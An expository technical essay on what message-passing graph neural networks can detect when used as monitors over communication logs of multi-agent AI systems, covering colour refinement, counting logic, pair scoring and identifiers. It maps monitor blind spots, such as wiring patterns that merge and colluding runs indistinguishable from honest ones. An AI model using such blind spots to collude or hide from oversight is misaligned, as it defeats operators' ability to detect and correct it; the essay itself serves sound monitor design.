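Every round adds one level of nested quantifiers, so a colour from round t has a formula of depth t. If two graphs have different numbers of green agents, a sentence that counts the green agents separates them. That sentence is one level deeper than the formula for green.

For the other direction, suppose two agents have the same colour after t rounds, and take a graded modal formula of depth t, such as "at least n contacts satisfy ψ". The inner formula ψ has depth t − 1, so by induction its truth for a contact depends only on the contact's colour after t − 1 rounds. The two agents have equally many contacts of each colour after t − 1 rounds, so they have equally many contacts that satisfy ψ. The formula is therefore true of both agents or of neither. Combining such formulas with "and" and "not" can't distinguish the agents either.

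C2 formulas can also count agents that are not in contact with x. Colour refinement counts only contacts, but if two graphs have the same number of agents of each colour, this also fixes the number of non-contacts of each colour, which is the total minus the contacts, excluding x itself. For single agents in different graphs, the totals may differ. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* therefore matches the colours of single agents with graded modal logic, and whether colour refinement distinguishes two whole graphs with C2.

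*The Logical Expressiveness of Topological Neural Networks* (Akbari, Souza and Garg, 2026) describes a version of this theorem as a game, which is handy for checking small cases by hand. Two players have one pair of pebbles for each variable, with one pebble for each graph. In every round, Player I picks a set of agents in one graph and Player II picks an equally large set in the other. Player I then puts a pebble on a member of Player II's set, and Player II puts its partner on a member of Player I's set. Player I wins once the pebbled agents have different links in the two graphs. On the ring and the triangles, Player II never loses with two pairs, because every agent has two contacts and three non-contacts. With three pairs, Player I can win by covering a triangle, because no three agents in the ring are all in contact with each other. In general, k-WL, which colours groups of k agents,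 matches counting logic with k + 1 variables.

A third description uses trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. A homomorphism from a tree to an interaction graph maps each node of the tree to an agent so that nodes joined by an edge map to linked agents. Several nodes may map to the same agent. As Scheidt and Schweikardt recount, Dvořák and later Dell, Grohe and Rattan proved that colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms to both.

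A builder can often separate two graphs this way with little arithmetic. For example, a chain of six agents and a star of one lead agent with five subagents both have five links, but a tree of three nodes in a row has more placements in the star. The tree's middle node can go on any agent and each end on any of that agent's contacts, so the number of placements is the sum of the squared contact counts. This is 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18 for the chain and 25 + 5 = 30 for the star. Trees cannot separate the ring from the two triangles, because a tree with m edges has 6 × 2^m placements in both, with six choices for the first node and two for each later one. A triangle has 12 placements in the two triangles and none in the ring, but it is not a tree.

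### One network for all graphs

So far the question has been whether some network can separate a given pair of graphs, with weights that may depend on the pair. A monitor has one set of weights and has to work on every group the operator runs, including groups larger than any in training. A network expresses a pattern uniformly if it gives the right answer on every graph, of any size, with the same weights.

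Barceló and colleagues found exactly which first-order properties of single nodes a network without a readout can express uniformly when the features are labels from a finite set. They are the ones in graded modal logic. To show that such a network exists for every graded modal formula, they give each part of the formula its own position in the node vectors, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the agent that sends to three others, the computation goes like this:

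1. Position one holds 1 if the agent is flagged.
2. The first layer adds up position one over everyone the agent receives from, replaces any total above 1 by 1, and stores the result in position two. This marks the agents that receive from a flagged agent.
3. The second layer adds up position two over everyone the agent sends to, subtracts 2, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Three marked recipients give 3 − 2 = 1, and two give 0.

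The construction depends on the sum, because a maximum or a mean can lose the count. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* reports Schönherr and Lutz's result that, among first-order properties, averaging networks can express exactly those that modal logic without counting can express.

The other half of the theorem is that the monitor can't express any other first-order property, whatever AGG and COMB compute. Suppose a monitor should mark every coder if any agent in the system is flagged. Barceló and colleagues point out that a flagged agent at one end of a chain can't affect the vector of a coder at the other end if the chain is longer than the number of layers. If no path connects the two agents, adding layers doesn't help.

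The restriction to first-order properties matters because networks can also do arithmetic that first-order logic can't express. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a node with twice as many neighbours of one kind as of another. A network can compare how many coders and reviewers an agent contacts by subtracting one sum from the other, but no first-order formula makes this comparison for all numbers of contacts. So if a pattern can't be written as a formula because it compares two totals, a network may still detect it.

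With a readout fed back to the nodes, a network can express all of C2 on undirected graphs. The coder in the fourth row of the table is an example. One layer marks every agent with at least two flagged contacts. The readout then counts the marked agents in the whole system, while AGG counts the ones in contact with the coder. Suppose the system has three marked agents, one of them is in contact with the coder, and the coder is not marked. Then 3 − 1 = 2 marked agents are out of contact with the coder, so the pattern holds. Barceló and colleagues also prove that one readout at the last layer is enough for any C2 formula, though the network becomes much more complicated.

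An experiment with 5,000 synthetic graphs, each with 50 to 100 nodes in five colours, tested how much of this survives training. The easiest task was to find the red nodes in graphs that contain a blue node. A single layer with a readout classified every node correctly, even in graphs larger than those it had trained on. Seven layers without a readout reached 89% on chains, but answering "no" every time would score about 80%, because only about a fifth of the nodes were positive. On random graphs, where distances are shorter, seven layers without a readout reached 96.5%.

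Barceló and colleagues also tested a harder formula, which nested the condition "between N and M nodes that are not neighbours satisfy the previous formula" three deep. About half the nodes in the data were positive. On new graphs of the same size, the best network with a readout reached 80% accuracy, against 64% for the best network without one. The formula is in C2, so suitable weights exist, but training didn't find them. The readout didn't help on a real dataset of protein interactions, where the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 95.4 with it and 97.5 without. A readout is worth adding when the formula calls for one, but it may not improve other detectors.

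### Networks that exceed C2

Barceló and colleagues left open whether readout networks express anything in first-order logic beyond C2. Hauke and Wałęga (2026) proved that they do in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C^2*. Their example is a strict linear order. The graph of the five-agent committee's first round is also a strict linear order, since each agent reads everyone who spoke earlier. The usual definition needs three variables because it includes the rule that if x sends to y and y sends to z, then x sends to z.

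Hauke and Wałęga replace this condition with one about numbers. A graph without self-links is a strict linear order exactly when every two agents are linked and no two agents send to the same number of others. A readout network can check this for any number of agents by comparing the counts, but a C2 formula can't because it contains only finitely many numbers. Given any such formula, Hauke and Wałęga take an order so long that the agents near the middle have more incoming and outgoing arrows than the formula can count, and reverse one arrow there. The result is no longer a linear order, but the formula's truth value doesn't change.

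Their network relies on specially designed functions, including powers of ten. In *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, Funk and Kojelis show that six layers with plain sums and ReLU are enough. They prove that a graph with n agents is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 arrows and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 walks of two steps. The committee's first round has 10 arrows and 10 such walks. Reversing the arrow from agent 2 to agent 4 leaves 10 arrows but gives 12 walks, and the network detects the difference. Both papers extend their result to undirected graphs by replacing arrows with small arrangements of labelled nodes.

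This is consistent with the limit from the previous section. In the committee's first round, the agents have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incoming arrows. With the arrow reversed, they have 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Colour refinement separates these graphs in its first round, and so does the C2 sentence "some agent has exactly one incoming arrow". For a committee of 101 with an arrow reversed in the same way around the middle agent, the sentence would be "some agent has exactly 49 incoming arrows". The number in the sentence grows with the committee, so no single sentence separates the pairs at every size. The same network can separate them all, but it gives the same score to any two graphs that agree on every C2 sentence.

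Hauke and Wałęga make the same point in logical terms by writing their condition as an infinite list of C2 formulas. Two merged graphs satisfy the same formulas in the list, so either both meet the condition or neither does.

If a pattern needs a third variable in any single formula, a network may be unable to detect it, but a builder has to find a merged pair before ruling the pattern out. The triangle needs a third variable, and a network can't detect it because a merged pair exists. The linear order also needs a third variable, but it has no merged pair, so a network can still detect it.

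The gap between readout networks and logic arises because agents can have unlimited numbers of links. Funk and Kojelis show that the gap closes if each agent's links are capped at a fixed number, however large the system gets. The first-order properties that a readout network can express are then exactly those in graded modal logic extended with "at least k agents anywhere in the system". The same holds if AGG counts repeats only up to a fixed number. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025) proved in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* that if AGG is limited in this way and there is no readout, the match with graded modal logic covers all properties the network can express, not just first-order ones.

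A pipeline meets the condition on links, since each agent has at most two contacts however long the chain is, but a committee in which everyone reads everyone does not. When the condition holds, Soeteman and ten Cate prove that every network without a readout is equivalent to some graded modal formula, provided the features are labels from a finite set. This includes a network that compares coder contacts with reviewer contacts. If each agent has at most eight contacts, for example, a formula can list every combination that counts as a match. An auditor could in principle write such a trained monitor as a formula and read off which patterns it reports.

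## Which coordination structures are merged and which are not

If all the agents in a group are copies of one another and the log records only who talked to whom, a message-passing network can tell two groups apart only by how their agents are linked. It can distinguish chains, stars and hierarchies when it classifies the group as a whole. It can fail when similar agents talk to each other in closed loops, because colour refinement doesn't record where a loop closes.

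### Merged pairs

The easiest merged pairs to find are pairs of regular graphs. Every agent in a regular graph has the same number of contacts, so refinement gives them all the same colour. Arvind, Köbler and colleagues (2015), in *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness*, give any two different regular graphs with the same number of nodes and the same number of contacts per node as the simplest case in which refinement fails.

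Eight agents with three contacts each can form two closed cells of four, where everyone talks to everyone else in their cell, or they can sit at the corners of a cube and talk along its edges. Both systems have 12 links, but the cells contain 8 triangles and the cube contains none. Information from one agent can reach only three others in the cells but all seven others in the cube. If each cell is a team, a record of each agent's team would let a monitor separate the two graphs, because no links run between teams in the cells, while any division of the cube into two teams of four leaves some links between them.

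Six agents with three contacts each can also be organised in two ways that a graph neural network can't distinguish. In the first, cross-checking, the agents form two teams of three, and each agent talks to everyone in the other team and no one in its own. In the second, each team is a triangle, and each agent also talks to one counterpart in the other team. Both designs have 9 links, but the first has no triangles and the second has 2. They can be made from the familiar pair of two triangles and a ring of six by swapping links and non-links, which turns the two triangles into the first design and the ring into the second.

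*On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction for teams of any size s from three upward. Both designs have s² links. With two teams of ten, each design has 100 links, but the joined teams contain 240 triangles and the cross-checking design contains none. Recording each agent's team also lets the monitor tell these designs apart. In teams of three, for example, each agent has three contacts outside its own team under cross-checking and one in the joined triangles.

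Some directed graphs are also merged, as with the replies in the earlier example. If the log doesn't mark which endorsements are mutual, a network with separate sums for incoming and outgoing arrows can't distinguish four agents who each endorse the next in a circle from two pairs who endorse each other. In both graphs, each agent gives one endorsement and receives one, but the pairs contain two mutual endorsements and the circle contains none.

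Adding a "mutual" flag to each arrow separates the circle from the pairs. So does counting how many different agents each agent deals with, which is two in the circle and one in the pairs. A monitor that ignored direction would therefore do better here than one that kept it. Neither method distinguishes one circle of six from two circles of three, because no endorsement is mutual in either graph and every agent deals with two others. Separating those would require something like a project label in the log, provided that each circle of three has its own project.

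Merged graphs don't have to be regular. Arvind and colleagues (2018) compare two rings of four joined by a single link with a ring of eight that has one extra link between opposite agents. Both graphs have 9 links, two agents with three contacts and six agents with two. Neither has a triangle, so adding triangle counts as a feature wouldn't separate them, but counting rings of four would, because the first graph has two and the second has none.

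Marking one agent in each graph, for example the lead, is enough to tell the two graphs apart. Suppose the lead is one of the two agents with three contacts. In the joined rings, the agent opposite the lead has two contacts who both talk to the lead. In the ring of eight, no agent except the lead has two such contacts.

A lead who talks to everyone doesn't always help the monitor tell structures apart, though. For example, a lead may have six subagents who also talk among themselves, either in a ring or in two triangles. Both systems have 7 agents and 12 links, but the ring version has 6 triangles and the other has 8. In both, the lead gets its own colour and all six subagents share another, because each subagent is linked to the lead and two other subagents. A record of each subagent's subtask would separate the graphs if the subagents in each triangle share a subtask.

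This last pair illustrates a general method for checking a real log. Arvind and colleagues prove that rearranging the links among agents of one final colour changes no agent's colour anywhere in the graph, as long as each agent keeps the same number of contacts inside that colour class. This is because agents outside the class keep the contacts they had, and agents inside it only swap contacts for others of the same colour. The same argument works for links between two classes. A builder can run refinement on a log, look at the links inside each colour class, and ask whether a different arrangement would worry the operator. If it would, the log needs more data or the monitor needs a different architecture.

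### What a network can count

Many suspicions are about small patterns, such as a triangle or a relay, and a monitor might count how often each one occurs. Arvind and colleagues determined exactly which of these counts colour refinement fixes. A copy of a pattern here is a set of links that form the pattern. Extra links among the same agents don't matter, and the same agents can hold several copies: a triangle contains three copies of three agents in a row. Merged graphs always contain equally many copies of a pattern in only two cases, apart from patterns that add isolated agents to these:

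- The pattern is a star, meaning one agent with any number s of contacts. A single link is the smallest star.
- The pattern is two links that have no agent in common.

For every other pattern, some merged pair has different counts. The positive half of the theorem comes from two formulas. If agent i has d_i contacts and the graph has m links, then:

number of stars with s contacts = sum over all agents i of C(d_i, s)

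number of pairs of separate links = C(m, 2) − sum over all agents i of C(d_i, 2)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The second formula holds because any two links either share an agent or don't. Both numbers depend only on how many contacts each agent has, so a builder could compute them from those counts without a neural network.

A monitor may only need to know whether a pattern occurs at all. This adds just three patterns to the list, again ignoring isolated agents: three agents in a row plus one separate link, three in a row plus two separate links, and two separate rows of three. The ring of six and the two triangles show the difference between a fixed count, a fixed presence and neither:

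| Pattern | Copies in the ring | Copies in the two triangles | What colour refinement fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents in a row | 6 | 6 | The count |
| Two separate links | 9 | 9 | The count |
| Three in a row plus a separate link | 12 | 18 | Presence only |
| Two separate rows of three | 3 | 9 | Presence only |
| Four agents in a row | 6 | 0 | Neither |
| Triangle | 0 | 2 | Neither |

The theorem covers all graphs, but a particular system may be easier to monitor. For example, if an operator runs only hierarchies, colour refinement separates any two that differ, so its output determines every count.

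The table's first and fifth rows apply to relays, in which one agent passes something to another through go-betweens. A relay through one go-between is three agents in a row, which is a star with two contacts, so a graph neural network can count these. The count includes cases where the two ends are also in direct contact. A relay through two go-betweens is four agents in a row, and a network may not be able to tell whether a group has one.

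The reason is the difference between a walk, which may visit the same node repeatedly, and a path, which may not (Grohe, 2020, *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec*). Message passing can count walks because each layer moves information one step along the links, including straight back to where it came from. By the same method used for trees earlier, the ring and the two triangles each have 6 × 2³ = 48 three-step walks.

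In both graphs, 36 of the 48 walks double back at some point and 12 don't. In the ring, each of those 12 walks visits four different agents, so they are the six paths, each taken in both directions. In the triangles, each of the 12 goes around once and ends where it started. Telling a relay from a round trip requires checking whether the last agent is also the first, and colour refinement doesn't check this.

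Suppose an operator wants an alarm whenever a piece of information passes through four different agents. If the log records only which agents are linked, no message-passing network can raise this alarm correctly for every graph. The operator could have each message list the agents that handled its content earlier. The number of different handlers then becomes a feature of the link, so the network no longer has to infer it from the graph's structure.

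### Scoring two agents together

An operator who wants to break up a coalition needs to know which agents are colluding with each other. A monitor may therefore score pairs of agents, usually by combining their final vectors.

Agents 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, and agents 4, 5 and 6 form the other. All six have the same vector, so agents 1 and 2, who exchange messages, get the same pair score as agents 1 and 4, who never have. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 exchange messages and 9 do not. Any threshold flags all 15 pairs or none, and the score has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting the pairs that communicate. Pooling the vectors of larger sets has the same problem. There are 20 possible trios, and the two real triangles score the same as the other 18.

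This happens because a network that computes two agents' vectors independently can't capture the dependence between them, as *Improving Graph Neural Networks on Multi-node Tasks with the Labeling Trick* (2023) points out.

Using a stronger network to compute the individual vectors wouldn't fix this. *Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks* (Lachi, Ferrini and colleagues, 2025) proves this with symmetries, which are ways of exchanging agents that leave the pattern of links unchanged. Exchanging the two triangles is a symmetry that moves agent 2 to agent 4's place, and leaving everyone in place is a symmetry that keeps agent 1 where it is. No single symmetry turns the pair 1 and 2 into the pair 1 and 4, since only one of these pairs has a link. But a score built from separate vectors is the same for two pairs whenever each agent in one can be moved to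 its counterpart in the other, using a different symmetry for each agent if necessary. This holds for vectors from k-WL, however large k is, because every version of the test gives symmetric agents the same colour.

Scores for pairs can therefore fail even when the monitor can tell the whole graph apart from others. In the chain of six, agents 1 and 6 have the same colour, so agent 2 gets the same score with agent 1, its direct contact, as with agent 6, which is four steps away. In a hierarchy with one lead, two sub-leads and three workers under each sub-lead, every worker gets the same score with its own sub-lead as with the other one.

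One simple remedy is to give the scoring function an input that records whether the two agents are in contact. This works for the two triangles, the chain and the hierarchy, but not for the triangles joined by three links. Shao, Käfer and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs*, use that graph to show that a network can fail to distinguish links that are structurally different. Six of its links run inside a team and three run between teams, and no symmetry maps one kind onto the other. Yet all nine join agents of the same colour, so a monitor for unusual contact between teams would give them all the same score. Counting the contacts that two linked agents share would separate the two kinds, because the agents share one contact if their link is inside a triangle and none if it is between triangles.

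To measure the effect in trained networks, Lachi and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,400 graphs. Each contains two pairs of nodes whose members have matching colours, although no symmetry of the graph maps one pair to the other. They trained each model to give the two pairs different representations. Four networks that combine separate node vectors succeeded on 0% of the test cases. Models that add information about the pair itself succeeded on 45% to 97%. The best of these, SEAL, labels the surrounding nodes by their distance from the pair before running the network. The 0% results only confirm the theorem, since such networks can't solve any case in the benchmark. The other results show that models can learn to distinguish the pairs when their architecture allows it.

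### Graphs that colour refinement identifies

Colour refinement identifies a graph if it distinguishes that graph from every other graph that isn't a relabelled copy of it. If a group's coordination graph is identified in this sense, a suitable message-passing network judging the group as a whole can distinguish it from any group wired differently. Many common coordination designs have such graphs.

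The monitor can identify any forest, which is a graph with no closed loops, whether in one piece or several. Pipelines, stars and hierarchies of any size are all forests. Arvind and colleagues' 2018 paper adds that if a graph can be identified, it can still be identified with a separate forest beside it, so an unrelated pipeline in the same log doesn't make the monitor less able to identify the structure.

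The monitor also identifies complete graphs, in which every agent is in contact with every other agent. If each of n agents has n − 1 contacts, there is only one way to draw the links. The monitor also identifies any other graph that is completely determined by its list of contact counts.

Arvind and colleagues found by direct inspection that colour refinement identifies every simple undirected graph with at most five nodes. So if a monitor watches five agents and records only undirected links, no two different coordination structures are merged. The result doesn't hold for directed graphs, as the circle of four endorsements shows.

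The most general positive result is about random graphs. Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved in 1980 that if a coin flip decides whether each pair of nodes has a link, colour refinement gives every node its own colour with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows. In *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024) extend this to random graphs of any density. The only obstacle they find is connected pieces that contain exactly one loop, which matter only when the average number of contacts stays roughly constant as the graph grows.

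For a graph outside these classes, a builder can run a test. Arvind and colleagues showed how to decide whether colour refinement identifies a given graph in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes and links. Part of the test is easy to do by eye. After refinement, the links inside each colour class must form one of five arrangements:

- no links at all
- every possible link
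- separate pairs
- every possible link except separate pairs
- a ring of five

For any other arrangement, there is a different one with the same contact counts, and the monitor cannot tell the two apart. This is true of six subagents in a ring but not of five.

Links between two classes are limited to a similar list of patterns. They must be absent, complete, or made up of separate stars, or include every possible link except those that would form such stars. A graph can pass both checks and still be merged with another, because the classes may fit together in more than one way. For example, suppose four leads each have their own assistant and reviewer, the leads also work in pairs, and so do the reviewers. If the reviewers of paired leads are themselves paired, the twelve agents form two separate groups of six. Otherwise, all twelve are connected. Each agent has the same kinds of contacts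 either way, so the two systems are merged. The full test includes conditions that rule out such cases.

### Separating graphs within one family

If an operator's platform produces only certain kinds of graph, colour refinement may not need to identify each one, only to separate those graphs from each other. For example, it separates any two single rings of different length because they have different numbers of agents, even though it can't separate a ring of six agents from two triangles.

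*Color Refinement Distinguishes Connected Rooted Outerplanar Graphs* (Coste, Csikós and Viennot, November 2026) proves a result of this kind for a much larger family. Colour refinement separates any two connected rooted outerplanar graphs that aren't copies of each other. An outerplanar graph can be drawn on paper without crossing links and with every node on the outer boundary. In a rooted graph, one node starts with a colour that no other node has.

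The lead agent can serve as the root, so the log only has to mark the lead. The mark is unnecessary if refinement already gives some agent a unique colour. A pipeline with a few non-crossing feedback links is outerplanar, and so is a pipeline whose members all communicate with a lead. The joined rings of four and the ring of eight with its extra link are also outerplanar, which is why marking a single agent was enough to distinguish them.

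The theorem fails without a root. Coste and colleagues give two connected outerplanar graphs that colour refinement merges, one with two triangles and one with none. The theorem also requires both graphs to be outerplanar, since they show a rooted outerplanar graph that is merged with a rooted graph outside the family. The graph of a lead with six subagents in a ring isn't outerplanar, because it can't be drawn with all seven agents on the boundary. A builder who relies on the theorem therefore has to know that every graph the system can produce is outerplanar, even when agents misbehave.

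### Which case agent systems resemble

An operator can take little reassurance from the theorem about random graphs, because agent systems usually run from templates. A template creates identical agents in identical positions, which is nearly the opposite of deciding each link by a coin flip.

Real runs depart from their template, for example when an agent fails or contacts someone unexpectedly. Anastos and colleagues calculated how much random change is enough for colour refinement to almost always give every node its own colour. In any graph with n nodes, it is enough to add or remove each possible link with a probability slightly above log n / n, where log is the natural logarithm. For 200 agents this comes to about 530 changes, which is more than the 300 links in the whole system if each agent has three contacts.

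Smaller amounts of noise leave some groups untouched. Anastos and colleagues give the example of a graph made of many separate pieces, each with at most ten nodes and three contacts per node, changed at one twentieth of that rate. A fleet of 1,000 agents in 125 separate teams of eight fits this description. It would undergo about 170 random changes, which would leave about eight teams with their original wiring on average. A monitor still couldn't tell whether one of those teams was two closed cells or a cube.

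The template matters more than the noise. For verdicts on whole groups, most simple templates are safe, because pipelines, stars and hierarchies are forests and a committee in which everyone reads everyone is a complete graph. The risky templates give identical agents a fixed number of peers. For example, having every agent review two others and receive two reviews is a natural way to share work evenly, but it produces regular graphs that colour refinement can't split. Dividing agents into equal closed teams has the same effect.

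Scores for pairs are at risk under nearly all templates. Lachi and colleagues measure the symmetry of a graph by comparing its number of final colours with its number of nodes:

symmetry = 1 − (colours − 1) / (nodes − 1)

The result is 0 if every node has its own colour and 1 if all nodes share one. They applied it to twelve real networks, including citation networks and knowledge graphs, and got values from 0.01 to 0.67. Simple agent systems without features mostly come out higher:

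| System | Agents | Final colours | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of six | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Lead with 20 subagents | 21 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Committee of five | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two closed cells of four | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Lachi and colleagues also trained models to predict missing links in the twelve networks. On each of the five least symmetric networks, at least one model that combines separate node vectors ranked in the top three. On the five most symmetric, none did, and SEAL came first every time. On the most symmetric network, which had no node features, SEAL scored 25.8 out of 100 on a measure that rewards ranking the true link near the top, while the four plain graph neural networks scored between 0.4 and 8.4.

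Shao and colleagues found a similar decline on synthetic graphs where they controlled the share of links that look like at least one other link. When this share was high, the message-passing networks scored up to 15% below LINKX, a model that doesn't use message passing. The share is at most 40% in many real networks, but it is 80% in a pipeline of six agents and 100% in a star.

These comparisons suggest that agent graphs without features belong at the difficult end of the range, but neither study used agent logs. A high value doesn't always mean the network has lost information. All 20 links in a star are alike, so a monitor that scores them equally represents the wiring correctly. But in the hierarchy with two sub-leads, equal scores hide which sub-lead a worker reports to.

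Templates can also produce exact copies of the same graph, a problem that a more powerful architecture can't fix. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) tested eleven standard collections of graphs, and in eight of them a single round of colour refinement separated all graphs that differ. But in one collection, drawn from film data, 81% of the graphs had an exact copy elsewhere in the collection. An operator who runs one template thousands of times should expect many copies too. If an honest run and a colluding run leave the same graph, as in the committee of five, a monitor can't tell them apart by their wiring, even if colour refinement identifies that graph.

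## When agents' text, roles and timing lift the limit

Most of the merged graphs so far came from logs that recorded nothing about the agents themselves, but real logs usually contain at least each agent's role and the text it wrote. Refinement uses these features as its starting colours, and *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) notes that they can increase a network's power. The limit disappears if every agent has a different feature, but much of it can remain if features repeat or differ only slightly.

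### Six agents with six roles

Suppose the six agents are a planner, a researcher, a coder, a tester, a reviewer and a writer. The ring links them in this order and then links the writer back to the planner. In the two triangles, the first three talk among themselves and so do the last three. After one round of refinement, an agent's colour consists of its own role and the roles of its contacts:

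| Agent | Contacts in the ring | Contacts in the two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | researcher, writer | researcher, coder |
| Researcher | planner, coder | planner, coder |
| Coder | researcher, tester | planner, researcher |
| Tester | coder, reviewer | reviewer, writer |
| Reviewer | tester, writer | tester, writer |
| Writer | reviewer, planner | tester, reviewer |

The researcher and the reviewer have the same colours in both graphs, but the other four agents don't, so one round separates the graphs. Each column also lists every link in its graph, which is enough to redraw it. The same is true for any group whose agents all have different features, so no other graph can have the same colours, and the theorem doesn't limit which graphs the monitor can tell apart from it. Scores for pairs improve too, because the planner's vector can now contain the roles of its contacts.

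Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks*, prove that when each agent has a unique identifier, one layer and a readout can represent any yes-or-no property of the whole group, provided group size has an upper bound. Scoring single agents may take more layers, since information moves only one step per layer. Sato (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks can Recover the Hidden Features*, cites Loukas's result that message passing with unique identifiers and unlimited depth can compute anything a general-purpose computer can.

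These results assume vectors that are long and precise enough. Among 200 agents there are 19,900 pairs, each either linked or not. A pooled vector that distinguishes every possible wiring therefore needs at least 19,900 bits, or about 1,244 numbers of 16 bits each. A monitor that only has to recognise a few patterns can use far fewer bits.

Even a single round of refinement can be expensive if the network's internal messages are small. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, studied networks without node features that must choose new colours from a limited list, with one set of weights for all graphs. In the worst case, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to

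D + m / (w · p)

where D is the largest distance between two nodes, m is the number of links, and each message consists of w numbers with p bits each. The difficulty is that distant nodes must get the same new colour exactly when their neighbourhoods match, which takes coordination across the graph. If the network may use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake, one layer with short messages is enough, given a long enough list of colours. For 200 agents with 2,000 links and messages of 64 16-bit numbers, m / (w · p) is only about 2, so this cost matters more for much larger systems.

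### How many agents have to differ

Marking one agent in each graph as the lead is enough to separate the ring from the triangles, even if the other agents are all alike. After one round, both graphs have one lead, two agents in contact with it and three that aren't, so the counts still agree. In the second round, the lead's contacts get different colours in the two graphs, because in the ring each also talks to an agent that isn't in contact with the lead, while in the lead's triangle each talks to the lead's other contact. A monitor therefore needs at least two layers to benefit from the mark.

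To detect whether the lead itself is in a triangle, Soeteman and ten Cate use three layers, each of which replaces an agent's number with the sum of its contacts' numbers. The lead starts at 1 and everyone else at 0. In the triangle, the lead's number goes from 1 to 0 to 2 to 2, while in the ring it goes from 1 to 0 to 2 to 0. The last number counts the three-step walks that start and end at the lead.

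Whether a mark helps the monitor depends on which agent gets it. In the example of the lead whose six subagents form either a ring or two triangles, marking the lead adds nothing because it already has its own colour. Marking one subagent lets the monitor tell the two systems apart.

Even several different roles can fail to distinguish two graphs. Two teams that each consist of a planner, a coder and a tester form two triangles. The same six agents could also form a ring, with the order planner, coder, tester repeated twice. In both graphs, every planner talks to one coder and one tester, and the same holds for the other roles, so refinement cannot tell the graphs apart even with all three roles included. If one of the two planners has an extra tool and the log records it, refinement separates the graphs in the second round. Templates tend to repeat roles in this way, so a builder who relies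 on roles should run refinement with them included to check whether they separate the graphs.

### Copies that write nearly the same text

The limit still applies in full when agents write exactly the same text, because their text embeddings are then equal. Two agents rarely do this, but copies of one agent with the same prompt and input may, especially if the operator has turned off random sampling.

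More often, the copies' texts differ by a few words, so their embeddings differ slightly. Colour refinement compares features exactly, so it gives each agent its own colour, but a trained network can't rely on such small differences.

Suppose that changing a group's embeddings by a total of δ changes its score by at most Kδ. Take a ring and a pair of triangles, where the embeddings in each graph lie within a total distance δ of the same common value. If every embedding equaled that value, the monitor could not tell the two graphs apart and would give both the same score s. Their actual scores therefore lie between s − Kδ and s + Kδ. With K = 5 and δ = 0.01, the scores differ by at most 0.1, and rewording the agents' messages can move either score anywhere within those bounds. Training can increase K to spread the scores out, but this amplifies the effect of rewording equally.

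A builder can estimate how much of the separation is usable. Run one agent several times on the same task, measure how far its embeddings vary, give the same starting colour to agents whose embeddings are closer together than that, and then run refinement. Graphs that merge under these coarser colours are ones the monitor is unlikely to separate reliably. (Embeddings may also reflect an instruction an agent received rather than what it decided, which is a different problem.)

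### Numbering the agents

The builder could instead give each agent a number. These numbers are arbitrary, and if the platform assigns them at launch, the same group may get different numbers at the next launch. The monitor should give the group the same score under both numberings.

Requiring a network to give the same verdict however the nodes are numbered can cancel the benefit of numbering them. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, studied networks that score single nodes, sum over neighbours and have no readout, with a different real number identifying each node. They proved that, under this requirement, the identifiers add no power if COMB is continuous (tiny changes in its input never make its output jump) and the network keeps a gap between "yes" and "no".

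In the proof for a fixed gap, "yes" means a score of at least 1 and "no" a score of at most 0. Multiplying all the identifiers by a number that shrinks toward zero keeps them different from each other, so the verdict can't change. A "yes" score therefore stays at 1 or above, and a "no" score at 0 or below. Because the network is continuous, this still holds when all the identifiers reach zero. A network whose identifiers are all zero is an ordinary network without identifiers, so an ordinary network can give the same verdicts.

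Most practical networks are continuous, including those built with ReLU. Dropping the gap lets them do somewhat more, but they still can't recognise triangles. Soeteman and colleagues show that if such a network outputs "yes" for an agent in a ring of three, it must also output "yes" for an agent in a ring of six.

The argument fails when any two identifiers are at least a fixed distance apart, as whole numbers are. A continuous network with a gap can then express every property of an agent that depends only on the agents within some fixed number of steps. Whole-number identifiers can therefore lift the limit, unlike embeddings that are nearly equal.

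### Identifiers and noise among learning agents

The same limit came up earlier in systems where agents learn to cooperate. *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Morris, Barrett and Pretorius, 2022) studies agents that learn from rewards and exchange vectors before they act. (This is a different Morris from the one who helped prove the limit.) In many such systems, the exchange is a message-passing network with the agents as nodes, so the limit restricts what the agents can do rather than what a monitor can detect. Two agents in symmetric positions with identical observations always get the same output, and the group can't respond differently to two communication graphs that the network can't tell apart.

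Morris, Barrett and Pretorius tested two remedies for this limit on six communication methods. One gives each agent a unique identifier, encoded as a vector with a separate slot for each agent. The other fills 25% or 75% of each agent's observation with fresh random numbers. In theory, either remedy lets a network approximate any function of groups of agents up to a given size, although with random numbers it may occasionally fail.

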